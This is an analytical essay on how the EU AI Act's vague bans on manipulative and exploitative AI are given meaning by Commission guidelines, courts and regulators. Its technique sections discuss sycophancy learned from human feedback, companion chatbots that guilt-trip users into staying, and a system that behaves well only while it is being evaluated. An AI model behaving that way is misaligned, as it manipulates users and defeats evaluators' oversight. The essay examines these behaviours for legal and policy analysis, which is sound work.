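# How vague prohibitions on manipulative AI get their meaning after enactment

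## What do the bans on manipulative AI say, and why is their meaning open?

The European Union's general law on AI, the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), entered into force on 1 August 2024. It imposes few or no duties on most AI systems and many on those classed as high-risk, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices altogether. The first two concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques on people in a seriously harmful way. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that harmfully exploit people made vulnerable by age, disability, or their social or economic situation. Several US states and China have comparable bans.

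The European legislators left the central terms of both bans undefined, including "purposefully manipulative" and "significant harm". Their meaning for actual products has therefore had to come from official guidance, regulators' decisions, court cases and amendments.

### The two bans, element by element

Article 5(1)(a), as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it in its online edition of the Act, is a single sentence of just over ninety words. In plain terms it has four parts:

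1. Somebody supplies an AI system in the EU or uses one there.
2. The system uses techniques that are subliminal ("beyond a person's consciousness"), purposefully manipulative, or deceptive.
3. The techniques aim at a material distortion of people's behaviour, or have that effect. They weaken people's ability to make an informed decision by an appreciable amount, and people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
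4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold at once. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) (the Guidelines) also call for a plausible causal link from the technique through the distortion to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of legal commentaries, treats that link as a fifth condition. The ban therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that deceives people without doing anyone much harm, or one that harms people badly without using any of the listed techniques.

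Article 5(1)(b) covers a system that "exploits any of the vulnerabilities" of a person or group due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It still requires material distortion and significant harm, but it has no list of techniques and no clause about informed decisions. The two bans are easy to confuse. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German federal network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur), lists the conditions of Article 5(1)(b) as subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, distortion and harm, which are the conditions of Article 5(1)(a). This is presumably a copying error, since the examples on the same page are correct.

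Both bans apply to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that trains a language model and offers it in the EU as a chat app is a provider, wherever the firm is based. A bank that uses the app in customer service is a deployer, but a person who chats with it at home for personal reasons is not. A firm can be both a provider and a deployer. The European Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulative behaviour, and expects deployers not to bypass those safeguards. The Act doesn't cover research and testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

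Article 3 of the Act defines commercial terms such as "provider", "deployer", "placing on the market" and "putting into service", but not the psychological terms in the ban. It does not define "subliminal techniques", "purposefully manipulative techniques" or "deceptive techniques", as the Commission acknowledges in the Guidelines. It also does not define "materially distorting", "appreciably", "informed decision", "vulnerabilities" or "significant harm".

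The nearest thing to a set of definitions is in the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page. Recitals help courts interpret an article but are not binding by themselves. This one describes significant harms as "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, but "sufficiently important" is as much a matter of degree as "significant". Under the recital, small harms may add up over time, and the harm need not be intended. The ban does not cover lawful medical treatment, such as psychotherapy with consent, and common advertising practices that comply with the law are not manipulative "in themselves". Denemark (2025) still finds the notion of significant harm ambiguous in *Regulating the Unseen*, a law article on subliminal techniques in disinformation.

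Some of the doubt comes from grammar. In "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", the word "purposefully" may or may not modify "deceptive". The Commission treats deception as a separate category, so on its reading deception need not be purposeful. It is also unclear how "purposefully" fits in a ban that also covers unintended effects. The Commission answers that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without any human intending it to.

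### From subliminal messages to manipulation in general

The ban was originally much narrower. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 covered only systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", and only where somebody deployed them "in order to" distort behaviour. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021), Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager gave the example of a toy with a voice assistant that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous. The example doesn't suit a ban on subliminal techniques, because the child can hear the toy. It fits the neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, and the German regulator now lists an AI toy of this kind under that ban.

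Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, called the proposed ban unnecessary, given other legal safeguards, and blamed it on unfounded fears of technological mind control. Other critics thought it missed what they saw as the real danger, software that learns where an individual's decisions are weak and exploits those weaknesses, with or without hidden stimuli. The legislators mostly followed these other critics. A negotiating draft from late 2022 already covered techniques that had the effect of distorting behaviour, as well as those that aimed to. By spring 2023, the draft described in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), a law firm's overview, had added manipulative and deceptive techniques, groups of persons, the clause on informed decisions, and the word "significant". The European Parliament voted for a similar text on 14 June 2023, and most of it survived into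 the Act.

| Part of the ban | Proposal, April 2021 | Adopted text, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal only | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Wider |
| People affected | A person | A person or a group | Wider |
| Aim | Distortion as the purpose | Distortion as the purpose or the effect | Wider |
| Distortion | "Materially distort", with no further test | Must also appreciably impair an informed decision, and change it | Narrower |
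| Kind of harm | Physical or psychological | Any kind, including financial | Wider |
| Degree of harm | Any | Significant | Narrower |
| Likelihood of harm | "Likely" | "Reasonably likely" | Unclear |
| Vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b) | Groups vulnerable through age or disability | Individuals too, and social or economic situation | Wider |

This broadening of the ban matters most for chatbots. A chatbot influences users through words they can read, so the 2021 proposal would hardly have applied to it. Under the adopted text, a chatbot that openly deceives or manipulates users can fall within the ban, even if its provider shows that nobody intended it to do so.

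Two other changes, however, restrict the bans. The first is the clause on informed decisions, which follows almost word for word a definition in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's 2005 consumer law. The Commission recommends the UCPD as a source of inspiration for reading the clause. The clause appears only in Article 5(1)(a), although the Commission applies much the same idea of distortion to both bans. The second is the word "significant", which limits the effect of the change in the row above it. The 2021 proposal did not cover a chatbot that persuades a user to hand over a modest sum, because the harm was financial. The Act probably does not cover it either, because the harm is small.

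The legislators widened the ban by adding categories (deception, groups, money) and narrowed it by adding thresholds ("appreciably", "significant"). A company's lawyers can usually tell in advance whether a loss is financial, but they have more trouble telling whether it is significant, and much of the redrafted ban's reach depends on that.

### Why legislators leave words open

Terms like these have what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961), meaning that their application to some cases stays unsettled until someone with authority decides. His standard example was a rule banning vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the rule alone doesn't settle whether an electric toy car is one, so an official or a judge has to choose.

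Hart thought this happens even with careful drafting, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided how to treat the cases they did not foresee. Both points apply to Article 5. The Commission published its proposal nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, with a talking toy in mind. A companion chatbot, one designed to act as a friend or partner, may tell a lonely user that it will be sad if he logs off. In 2021 hardly anyone in Brussels had a reason to ask whether that is manipulation or just what the user signed up for.

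Louis Kaplow, a lawyer and economist at Harvard, drew a related distinction in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), based on when a law gets its content. A rule, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, gets its content before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides what was reasonable after a crash. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply, since every driver has to guess what a court would say and every court has to decide. Kaplow concluded that rules are worth the extra work when the same conduct comes up often, and that standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

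Persuasion by chatbot is awkward on this account. It happens millions of times a day, which is a reason to write a rule, but hardly any two conversations are alike, so nobody has managed to write a good one. The legislators chose a standard for it, though they came closer to rules elsewhere in Article 5. Article 5(1)(e), for example, forbids building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. A company can check whether it complies with that ban without having to find out how people felt or what they lost.

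The contrast became sharper in July 2026, when the legislators amended the Act to ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they wrote that it was necessary to "define clearly the scope" of the new prohibition. Under the preamble, the provider of a system not meant for such images is liable only if the output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble also lists safeguards that could help, such as data cleaning and output filters. "Reasonable and adequate" is still very open to interpretation, but a developer reading those paragraphs knows roughly what to test and what to build. The same amendment left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) and (b) unchanged.

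### Who can settle the meaning

A standard needs somebody to fill it in, and for the AI Act there are several candidates of unequal rank.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the bans mean. A national court may ask it to interpret a provision, and its answer then applies across the Union. Companies can also challenge EU-level decisions before it. Once the Court has ruled on a type of case, the standard starts to work much like a rule for cases of that type.

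National courts apply the Act in the disputes before them, and a court of last instance must in principle refer a question about its meaning to the Court of Justice of the EU if the answer is genuinely in doubt. The European Commission considers that the bans have direct effect, so people affected by a prohibited practice can ask a national court for an injunction without waiting for a regulator. Such a ruling binds the parties but not courts in other member states.

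Below the courts, national market surveillance authorities enforce the Act's rules on AI systems. Each member state designates at least one, and the European Data Protection Supervisor fills this role for the EU's own institutions. In cross-border cases, the Commission can end up deciding whether a system is a prohibited practice. The 2026 amendment gave the Commission more of this work. Under Article 75 as it now stands in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office, a part of the Commission, has exclusive competence over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. These categories include the best-known chatbots. The bank from the earlier example only deploys a system, so it still answers to its national authority.

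The AI Office must publish its decisions, so other developers should learn something from each one about what the wording means. But a company under investigation can offer commitments, and if the AI Office accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case without finding an infringement. Other developers then learn what satisfied the AI Office, but not whether the original conduct was illegal. If the AI Office imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

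The Guidelines rank last in authority, but for now they are by far the most detailed account of what the bans mean. Article 96 requires the Commission to write them. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025) describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court. Their examples are "merely indicative", every case needs its own assessment, and the Commission may amend or withdraw the Guidelines in the light of experience. The Commission also argues in them, though no court has to agree, that the bans should be read narrowly because they interfere most with the freedom of others and carry the highest fines.

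The Guidelines have influence even though they are not binding. The Commission asks national authorities to use them so that similar cases are decided the same way, and the German regulator has based its public explanation of Article 5 on them. They probably influence the AI Office even more. In competition law, the Court has held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines on fines without giving reasons, and a chatbot provider could make the same argument here. A private claimant in a national court is not bound in this way and can argue for a broader interpretation than the Commission's.

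### Dates and fines

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, including to systems that were already on the market. The Guidelines came out two days later, and versions in all official EU languages followed on 29 July 2025.

The Act's enforcement provisions began to apply on two dates. The rules on penalties applied from 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name their authorities. The chapter containing the market surveillance powers, the complaints procedure and the cross-border procedure was not among those that Article 113 of the Act brought forward, so it followed the general date of application, 2 August 2026. For a year, then, the Act provided for fines while the main investigative powers and procedures did not yet apply. The Commission's Guidelines nevertheless give 2 August 2025 as the start date for governance, enforcement and penalties, and the Future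 of Privacy Forum, in the opening post of its series, also treats the bans as enforceable from that day. Writing in early 2026, the Forum knew of no enforcement action.

Breaches of Article 5 carry the heaviest fine in the Act. The maximum is EUR 35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher for companies with turnover above EUR 500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendment extended similar treatment to somewhat larger firms, called "small mid-caps", for other breaches of the Act but not for breaches of Article 5.

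The AI Office has five years to act on an infringement involving a system it supervises. The period starts on the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, on the day it stops. A provider that releases a chatbot today may therefore be held responsible in 2031 for what the chatbot did this winter, under a reading of "significant harm" that no court has yet given.

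## Which techniques count as subliminal, manipulative or deceptive?

A single subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique is enough to meet the condition on techniques in Article 5(1)(a). The Article doesn't define these terms, so the European Commission does so in paragraphs 63 to 75 of the Guidelines. Most of its definitions are broader than the words alone suggest, but it narrows them somewhat with two exceptions, one for "merely incidental" manipulation and one for hallucination, or unintended false output. Both exceptions depend heavily on what the provider did to prevent harm.

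### Subliminal techniques

In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is one that affects people's behaviour without their noticing it. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) explain this with two thresholds. A stimulus passes the objective threshold when it is strong enough to change what a person does, and the subjective threshold when the person is aware of having perceived it. Subliminal stimuli pass the first but not the second. One of the paper's examples is a car that signalled energy consumption to its driver through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. The data suggested that people drove more economically, including those who reported not noticing any vibration.

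Most of the European Commission's examples fit this classical sense, but the last two do not.

| Example in the Guidelines | What the AI system does | Does the person perceive the stimulus? |
|---|---|---|
| Visual messages | Flashes images or text too briefly to register | No |
| Auditory messages | Plays words or sounds very quietly or under other sounds | No |
| Tactile stimuli | Causes faint physical sensations | No |
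| Subvisual and subaudible cueing | Uses stimuli that the senses cannot normally detect | No |
| Embedded images | Hides images inside other images | No |
| Misdirection | Draws attention to one thing so that people miss another | Yes |
| Temporal manipulation | Alters people's sense of time, causing impatience and dependence | Yes |

The fourth example is also odd, because a stimulus that the senses cannot detect at all presumably lies below both thresholds and so could not influence anybody.

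In misdirection, users can see everything on the screen but look in the wrong place. A subscription page with a large bright button for the expensive plan and small grey text for the free one would fit this description, as would much ordinary web design. An endless feed that makes an hour feel like ten minutes could plausibly count as temporal manipulation, though the Commission doesn't describe a product that uses this technique.

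This covers some "dark patterns", interface designs that steer users against their own interests. The legal scholar Mark Leiser had argued that the Act was too vague and might fail to cover some of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Protecting Consumers from the Dark*. In the consultation before the Guidelines, the policy group CAIDP Europe asked the Commission to recognise dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive, and the civil liberties group Liberties asked it to expand the definition of subliminal techniques.

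The Commission did expand it. Under paragraph 65, a technique is subliminal if it can influence people while they remain unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. Bermúdez and colleagues had proposed almost the same three-part test two years earlier. The wording is so close that the Commission probably took it from them, although its footnotes to the paragraph do not cite their paper. In that work, which Huawei funded, they offered the test as an ethical guide for design teams and did not claim that following it would satisfy the law.

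They wanted a broad definition because one limited to hidden stimuli would miss most real cases. Uber, for example, showed drivers how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target, which discouraged them from ending their shifts. In a 2014 experiment, researchers changed the order of the same 30 search results and shifted people's voting preferences by more than 20%.

The draft they were reading at the time, however, banned only subliminal techniques, so that one word had to cover every kind of manipulation. The legislators later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, but the Commission adopted the broad reading of "subliminal" anyway. The categories now overlap heavily. Denemark treats deepfakes and psychographic microtargeting as subliminal methods, although in the Guidelines deepfakes fit better under deception and microtargeting under manipulation. The label makes little difference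 because the prohibition's other conditions are the same for all three.

The phrase "how it works" causes more trouble because hardly any user knows how a language model arrives at a persuasive answer. On a literal reading, nearly every persuasive chatbot therefore uses a subliminal technique. Bermúdez and colleagues limit their definition by taking "technique" to mean a procedure that predictably produces its effect, which excludes a feature that only occasionally leaves a few users unaware. The Commission doesn't state such a limit for subliminal techniques and relies on the conditions on distortion and harm to narrow the prohibition.

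Paragraph 66 extends the discussion to brain-computer interfaces, virtual reality and "dream-hacking". In the Commission's example, a player controls a game with headgear that detects brain activity, and the AI covertly trains the player's brain to reveal bank details. The ban does not cover brain interfaces that are safe and respect privacy. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Neuwirth, 2023), a book on subliminal AI systems, raises similar concerns about what AI could do to the human mind in combination with other new technologies. *Brain stimulation may be a subliminal technique* (Bublitz, Kellmeyer and Molnár-Gábor, 2025) adds electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain to the techniques that might count.

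Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argued in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* that the concept of subliminal techniques should cover changes to people's preferences. A follow-up paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), described the loophole that a system may distort someone's preferences now and affect their behaviour only much later. The legislators did not add preferences to the ban. The Commission partly addresses this by mentioning values and opinions, but a breach still requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.

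Evidence that the classical subliminal techniques work is poor. According to Bermúdez and colleagues, any effects of subliminal stimuli tend to disappear within a tenth of a second, and the stimuli seem to trigger only actions that the person already intends. Grady made the second point in a 2022 article for the Center for Data Innovation, as an argument against having the ban at all.

The evidence for priming, the idea that words or images can change later behaviour without the person's knowledge, is also disputed. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, suggests that a chatbot's talk of heaven might prime a mentally ill user for self-harm. He cites a 1996 study by Bargh, Chen and Burrows on priming people to walk more slowly with words related to old age. A 2026 article on AI negotiation agents cited the same study as evidence of the danger of unconscious influence, and Replication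 Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) called that evidence "surprisingly weak". Krook expects a claim based on priming to face a very high bar in court. An authority would therefore struggle to win a case about flashed images, and the parts of the definition that go furthest beyond the ordinary meaning of "subliminal" are probably the most useful.

### Purposefully manipulative techniques

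The European Commission defines "purposefully manipulative" techniques as those that are "designed or objectively aim to influence, alter, or control" behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy and free choice. Although "purposefully" suggests intent, the word "objectively" makes the test depend on what the technique is suited to do. Such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances. Under Recital 29, it is enough that people cannot control or resist the influence, even if they notice it.

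The Commission gives two examples: background sounds or images that make users anxious, and persuasive messages tailored to a person's data or weaknesses. Both include the condition that the influence creates significant harm, so they describe complete violations, and developers learn little from them about where ordinary personalisation ends and manipulation begins.

Paragraph 69 contains the largest extension. It applies the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", and describes two ways in which this can happen:

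- **Training data.** A language model learns by predicting text. If the text contains many instances of manipulation, the model learns to produce those too.
- **Human feedback.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters prefer a flattering reply to an honest one, training strengthens flattery, though nobody asked for it.

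The wording of the Act gives this reading some support. In Article 5(1)(a), the AI system "deploys" the techniques, and "purposefully" describes the techniques, not the provider. Under Recital 29, an intention to cause harm is also unnecessary. An intention to distort behaviour "may not be presumed" where the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the provider or deployer could not control or reasonably foresee, which implies that an authority may presume it in other cases.

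The word "purposefully" then excludes very little. If a habit that a model picked up from its training data is purposeful, it is hard to think of a manipulative technique that isn't. The Commission addresses this problem with an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation, which does not count as purposeful if, wherever significant harm was reasonably likely, the provider took suitable steps to prevent or limit it.

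Under this wording, the same rare chatbot behaviour can be incidental in a product with good safeguards and purposeful in a product without them. This is a strange definition, because whether behaviour has a purpose should not depend on whether the company installed a filter. The Commission has more or less replaced a question about purpose with a duty of care. Developers may not mind, since they can document their safeguards much more easily than the purpose of a neural network's behaviour.

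The Guidelines do not define "incidental" either, but Franklin and colleagues' 2023 paper offers a workable account. It starts from Carroll and colleagues' *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which the Commission also cites on learned manipulation. On this account, a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. "As if" makes intent a matter of observable behaviour, with no need for a mind behind it. A system aims at an outcome through an action when four things are true:

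1. It could have done something else.
2. It can recognise when the outcome happens.
3. It predicts that the action will lead to the outcome.
4. The outcome is to its advantage, for example because training rewards it.

A companion chatbot might tell a lonely user that it will be sad if he logs off, when it could have said goodnight. If he stays, it receives another message, which is to its advantage if its training rewarded long conversations. The third condition is harder to establish, but a tester can vary the situation. If the plea appears mainly when users are about to leave and disappears when it could make no difference, the behaviour is systematic, and a provider would have trouble calling it incidental. If the chatbot mentions sadness at random points, it is more likely repeating a phrase from its training text.

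Frequency alone would be a poor test, because manipulative replies that occur in only one conversation out of ten thousand still form a pattern if they all go to people in a crisis. Covertness also has limits as a test, because, as Franklin and colleagues point out, a guilt trip can work on somebody who recognises it as one.

### Deceptive techniques

The European Commission does not apply the word "purposefully" to deception. It defines a technique as deceptive if it gives people false or misleading information, has the aim or effect of deceiving them, and steers their behaviour at the expense of their autonomy. Because the effect is enough, a chatbot can deceive people without any intent to do so. Franklin and colleagues defined deception in 2023 as an intentional act, which is closer to ordinary English. Someone who gives a traveller the wrong train time in good faith has misled her but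 has hardly deceived her. The Commission's definition protects the traveller better, but it also means that almost any influential false statement by a chatbot could fall under the ban, so the Commission needs an exception for hallucination.

The Commission's first example is the least controversial: a chatbot uses a synthetic voice to impersonate someone's friend or relative, resulting in a scam that causes significant harm. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, and requires deployers to label deepfakes. The Commission expects visible labels to reduce the risk of deception, but it adds in a footnote that a labelled system may still distort people's behaviour and breach the ban.

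Krook explains that labels can fail because people can be fooled by things they know are not real, as they are at a magic show. He also cites a study, funded by Meta, in which users were more likely to trust an application when it had labels and notifications disclosing its use of AI. Disclosure therefore does not make a deceptive chatbot lawful, though it is useful evidence for a provider.

The Commission's second example is an AI system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. This has little to do with persuasion. The Commission cites Lehman, Clune and colleagues' *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of anecdotes. In one, a researcher tested digital organisms in isolation to remove those that replicated too fast, and the organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test. The Commission's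 wording, however, is almost identical to a sentence in Franklin and colleagues' 2023 paper.

This example fits the ban awkwardly, because the system deceives testers but later harms mostly users. The ban could still apply, because it covers harm to "another person", and an evaluator who approves a dangerous system because it behaved well in the test has arguably taken a decision she would not otherwise have taken. Since the Act does not cover testing before release, any breach would occur at release. The Commission included the example because such behaviour defies human oversight, but it says only that the behaviour "may be prohibited" if significant harm is reasonably likely. To meet the description, a model would have to behave better during the test than afterwards, not merely notice that it is being tested.

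For hallucination, the Commission is more lenient. A generative system that incidentally presents false information "may not be considered to deploy deceptive techniques", given the state of the art. This applies in particular where the provider has:

- properly informed users about the system's limitations;
- built in appropriate safeguards to minimise false output; and
- not intended the system for sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely, and nobody has deployed it there.

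The last of these is difficult to apply to a general chatbot. Its provider may not have intended it as a medical product, but users ask it about their symptoms every day, and the Commission doesn't explain whether that counts as deployment in health. The exception can also shrink, because it depends on the state of the art. An error rate that was unavoidable in February 2025 may no longer be excusable once competitors find ways to reduce it.

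In *Beyond Accuracy*, a law article on hallucination, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) doubt that the first safeguard achieves much. They regard short disclaimers such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as liability shields that give users little help. They also count sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with and flattering its user, as a form of hallucination. That classification would let a provider claim the exception, but the Commission describes hallucination as a technical flaw that produces fabricated or incorrect information. Sycophancy is a habit reinforced by training on human feedback, so it fits much better under learned manipulation.

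Under paragraphs 74 and 75, the ban also covers combinations of techniques, so an authority need not sort every behaviour into a single category. The Commission is concerned about a feedback loop in which manipulation first acts on people's biases and emotions, which makes them less likely to question the false information that follows. For example, a chatbot might make a user anxious about his savings and then misdescribe an investment. Covering combinations widens the ban only modestly, because at least one listed technique must still be present.

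### The dispute over "purposefully"

Scholars disagree about how far the ban covers unintended manipulation. Li and colleagues read it most narrowly. In their view, "purposefully" implies "absolute proof of manipulative purpose", and the ban covers only manipulation that is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful. They conclude that sycophancy and other behaviours that emerge from training very probably fall outside it.

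Part of this is wrong, because the three kinds of technique are alternatives and manipulation need not be subliminal. The rest is contestable. The Act covers distortion as an "effect" as well as an objective, and Recital 29 allows for a presumption of intention. The Commission also expressly includes learned manipulation in paragraph 69 of its Guidelines, which Li and colleagues cite.

A provider facing a fine could still defend a version of their reading. The word "purposefully" belongs to the condition on techniques, and "effect" to the condition on distortion. A court could therefore require the technique to be purposeful without requiring the distortion to be intended. The Guidelines do not bind the court, and the Commission's argument for reading the bans narrowly would support the provider.

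Li and colleagues also worry that language models can steer people with accurate statements, through selection, framing and flattery. The Guidelines can cover more of this than Li and colleagues acknowledge, because only deception requires false or misleading information. A chatbot that manipulates somebody with true statements can still fall within the ban.

Krook reads the law more broadly, arguing that the Act treats intention as reasonable foreseeability. An authority would then ask whether AI manipulation caused harm and whether that harm was reasonably foreseeable. He relies on a recital from the European Parliament's 2023 draft, but the adopted Recital 29 keeps the relevant passage in similar terms. However, foreseeability has a smaller role in the recital than in his reading. It helps to decide when an authority may not presume an intention to distort, but a manipulative technique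 is still required. For example, a chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong may cause foreseeable harm without manipulating anyone.

Krook discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which had promised that they would live together in heaven. Krook thinks it would be exceptionally hard to prove that Eliza "purposefully" manipulated him, partly because the company wanted the man's attention and his death did not serve that aim. The argument about the company's aim is weak under Recital 29, because the provider need not have intended the harm. If the chatbot used manipulative techniques to keep him talking, it does not matter that the company lost a user. It would also be hard to prove that the conversations caused his death.

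Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, object to the vocabulary. They argue that "deploys" treats the AI system as a strategic actor and that "purposefully" brings mens rea, the guilty mind of criminal law, into a statistical process. In their view, authorities would then investigate what the system intended, when they should ask what output the configuration produced and which humans configured it. The paper proposes "output-effect analysis" instead.

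They are right about the grammar, and paragraph 69 is more explicit, stating that the system itself may deploy the techniques. Their reading of Recital 29 is less convincing. They take its passage on external factors to be about the system's intentions, but it concerns what the provider or deployer could foresee and mitigate, so it more naturally refers to the provider's or deployer's intentions. The practical consequences are also milder than they fear. An authority that follows the Guidelines looks at a technique's objective aim and its effect, which is already fairly close to output-effect analysis, and any fine goes to a company. A test based on effects alone would also lose the distinction between a systematic pattern and an accident, unless it drew that distinction in another way.

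Boine (2025), in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, considers the focus on subliminal techniques and purposeful manipulation too narrow and would instead define manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". The Commission comes close to this in saying that the bans aim partly to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", but its definitions concern autonomy and free choice. Boine's definition focuses on whose interests the influence serves. Under it, a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely man talking until four in the morning is probably manipulating him if it does so to sell him a subscription, but not if it does so because he is in danger and help is on its way, even if it uses the same words.

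## How much distortion and how much harm does the EU ban require?

Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system that uses a manipulative technique only if the technique impairs and changes somebody's decision. The changed decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

The European Commission's Guidelines illustrate this chain with a well-being chatbot that gives users tailored advice on physical and psychological exercises. Its provider wants to help users live healthily, but the chatbot exploits individual vulnerabilities and leads some users into dangerous habits, such as excessive sport without rest or water. The chatbot falls under Article 5(1)(a) if it is reasonable to expect that certain users will follow the advice and suffer a heart attack or another serious health problem, even if the provider intended none of this.

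The Commission does not explain which vulnerability the chatbot exploits, or how. Suppose one user, a runner, is ashamed of his weight, and the chatbot keeps bringing it up because he trains longer when it does. This fits the Commission's definition of a manipulative technique, since it works through a psychological weakness. Whether the ban applies then depends on how the technique affects him.

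### Impairing and changing a decision

The Commission describes appreciable impairment as a "substantially reduced ability" to make informed and autonomous decisions. This is stricter than the Act's wording, because an appreciable effect is normally one large enough to notice, which can be fairly small. An injured user could argue in court for a lower threshold on the ground that the Commission has replaced the legislators' word with a stronger one.

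The Commission's standard for an informed decision is also demanding. People must understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Hardly any chatbot users understand those effects. But the test is how much the technique reduced a person's ability to decide, so knowing little beforehand does not by itself count as impairment. The runner could have made a sensible decision if the chatbot had told him about dehydration and not mentioned his weight.

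The impairment must then change what the person does. The Act requires "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", but the Commission also counts behaviour that would not otherwise have occurred. This makes it easier to apply the ban to addictive products, because someone who stays up late talking to a chatbot may never have decided to do so. A court could still insist on a decision, as the Act does, although EU courts have interpreted that word broadly in consumer law.

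Following the UCPD, the Commission considers it enough that the technique is likely to change a user's decision, so an authority doesn't have to find a user whose decision actually changed.

### Objective and effect

The distortion can be either the objective of the technique or its effect. According to the Commission, the objective can be that of the provider, the deployer or the AI system itself, because the Act defines an AI system as one that may pursue "implicit" objectives. This objective is different from the product's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions and sales material. A provider is unlikely to list manipulation there, so authorities have to look at the design. The Commission's example is a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements and push them into seriously harmful purchases.

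The second route covers systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it, like the well-being chatbot. The Commission extends "effect" beyond its usual meaning of something that has already happened to include effects a system is capable of producing. An authority needs sufficient indication of such an effect, based on scientific knowledge and what is known about how the system affects people in practice, but it can act before an addiction develops.

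The two routes therefore differ less than they seem to. An authority that proves a manipulative objective doesn't have to prove that distortion occurred, but it still has to show that harm was reasonably likely, which it can hardly do if the technique doesn't work. So a provider that tries to manipulate people with subliminal messages but influences nobody probably escapes the ban.

### The average user and the particular user

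Whether a technique is likely to impair a decision depends on who is deciding. When a system affects a group, the Commission asks authorities to consider an average member of the targeted group. When that is difficult or ineffective, the Commission lets them consider specific individuals instead, for example when manipulation is highly personalised or harms specific vulnerable groups.

The choice between an average-user test and an individual test can decide a case. An average user of a fitness app probably stops running when he is thirsty, whatever the app tells him, but a user who is ashamed of his weight may keep going. The Commission's example refers to what "certain users" will do, so it is closer to the individual test.

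For chatbots, the individual test will probably become the usual one. A chatbot adapts its replies to each user, so any manipulation is nearly always personalised to some degree, and an average user would have received different messages. The individual test makes the ban broader but harder to comply with, because a provider can test its product on ordinary users but cannot recruit every kind of person who might react badly.

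### When harm is significant

The ban covers physical, psychological, and financial or economic harm. The Commission defines significant harm as "significant adverse impacts" on these interests, which is circular, and then lists five factors for judging significance:

1. Severity, judged by objective and observable effects, including how different harms combine.
2. Context and accumulation, including the person's existing condition and the joint effect of many small actions.
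3. Scale and intensity, including the number of people affected.
4. Vulnerability, since harm that is tolerable for most adults may be unacceptable for children, older people or people with disabilities.
5. Duration and reversibility. Lasting or irreversible harm typically qualifies, while short-term, reversible harm may not, unless it happens often.

The Commission derived these factors by analogy with other EU laws. It cites two judgments on nature conservation, one about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea and the other about a road scheme near Galway. It does not say how much weight each factor should carry.

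The extreme cases are fairly clear. The runner's heart attack counts as significant harm, as do other serious effects on health and the destruction of property. The Commission also considers the threshold met when a system encourages someone to commit violent crimes or self-harm, which is close to a fixed rule. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold.

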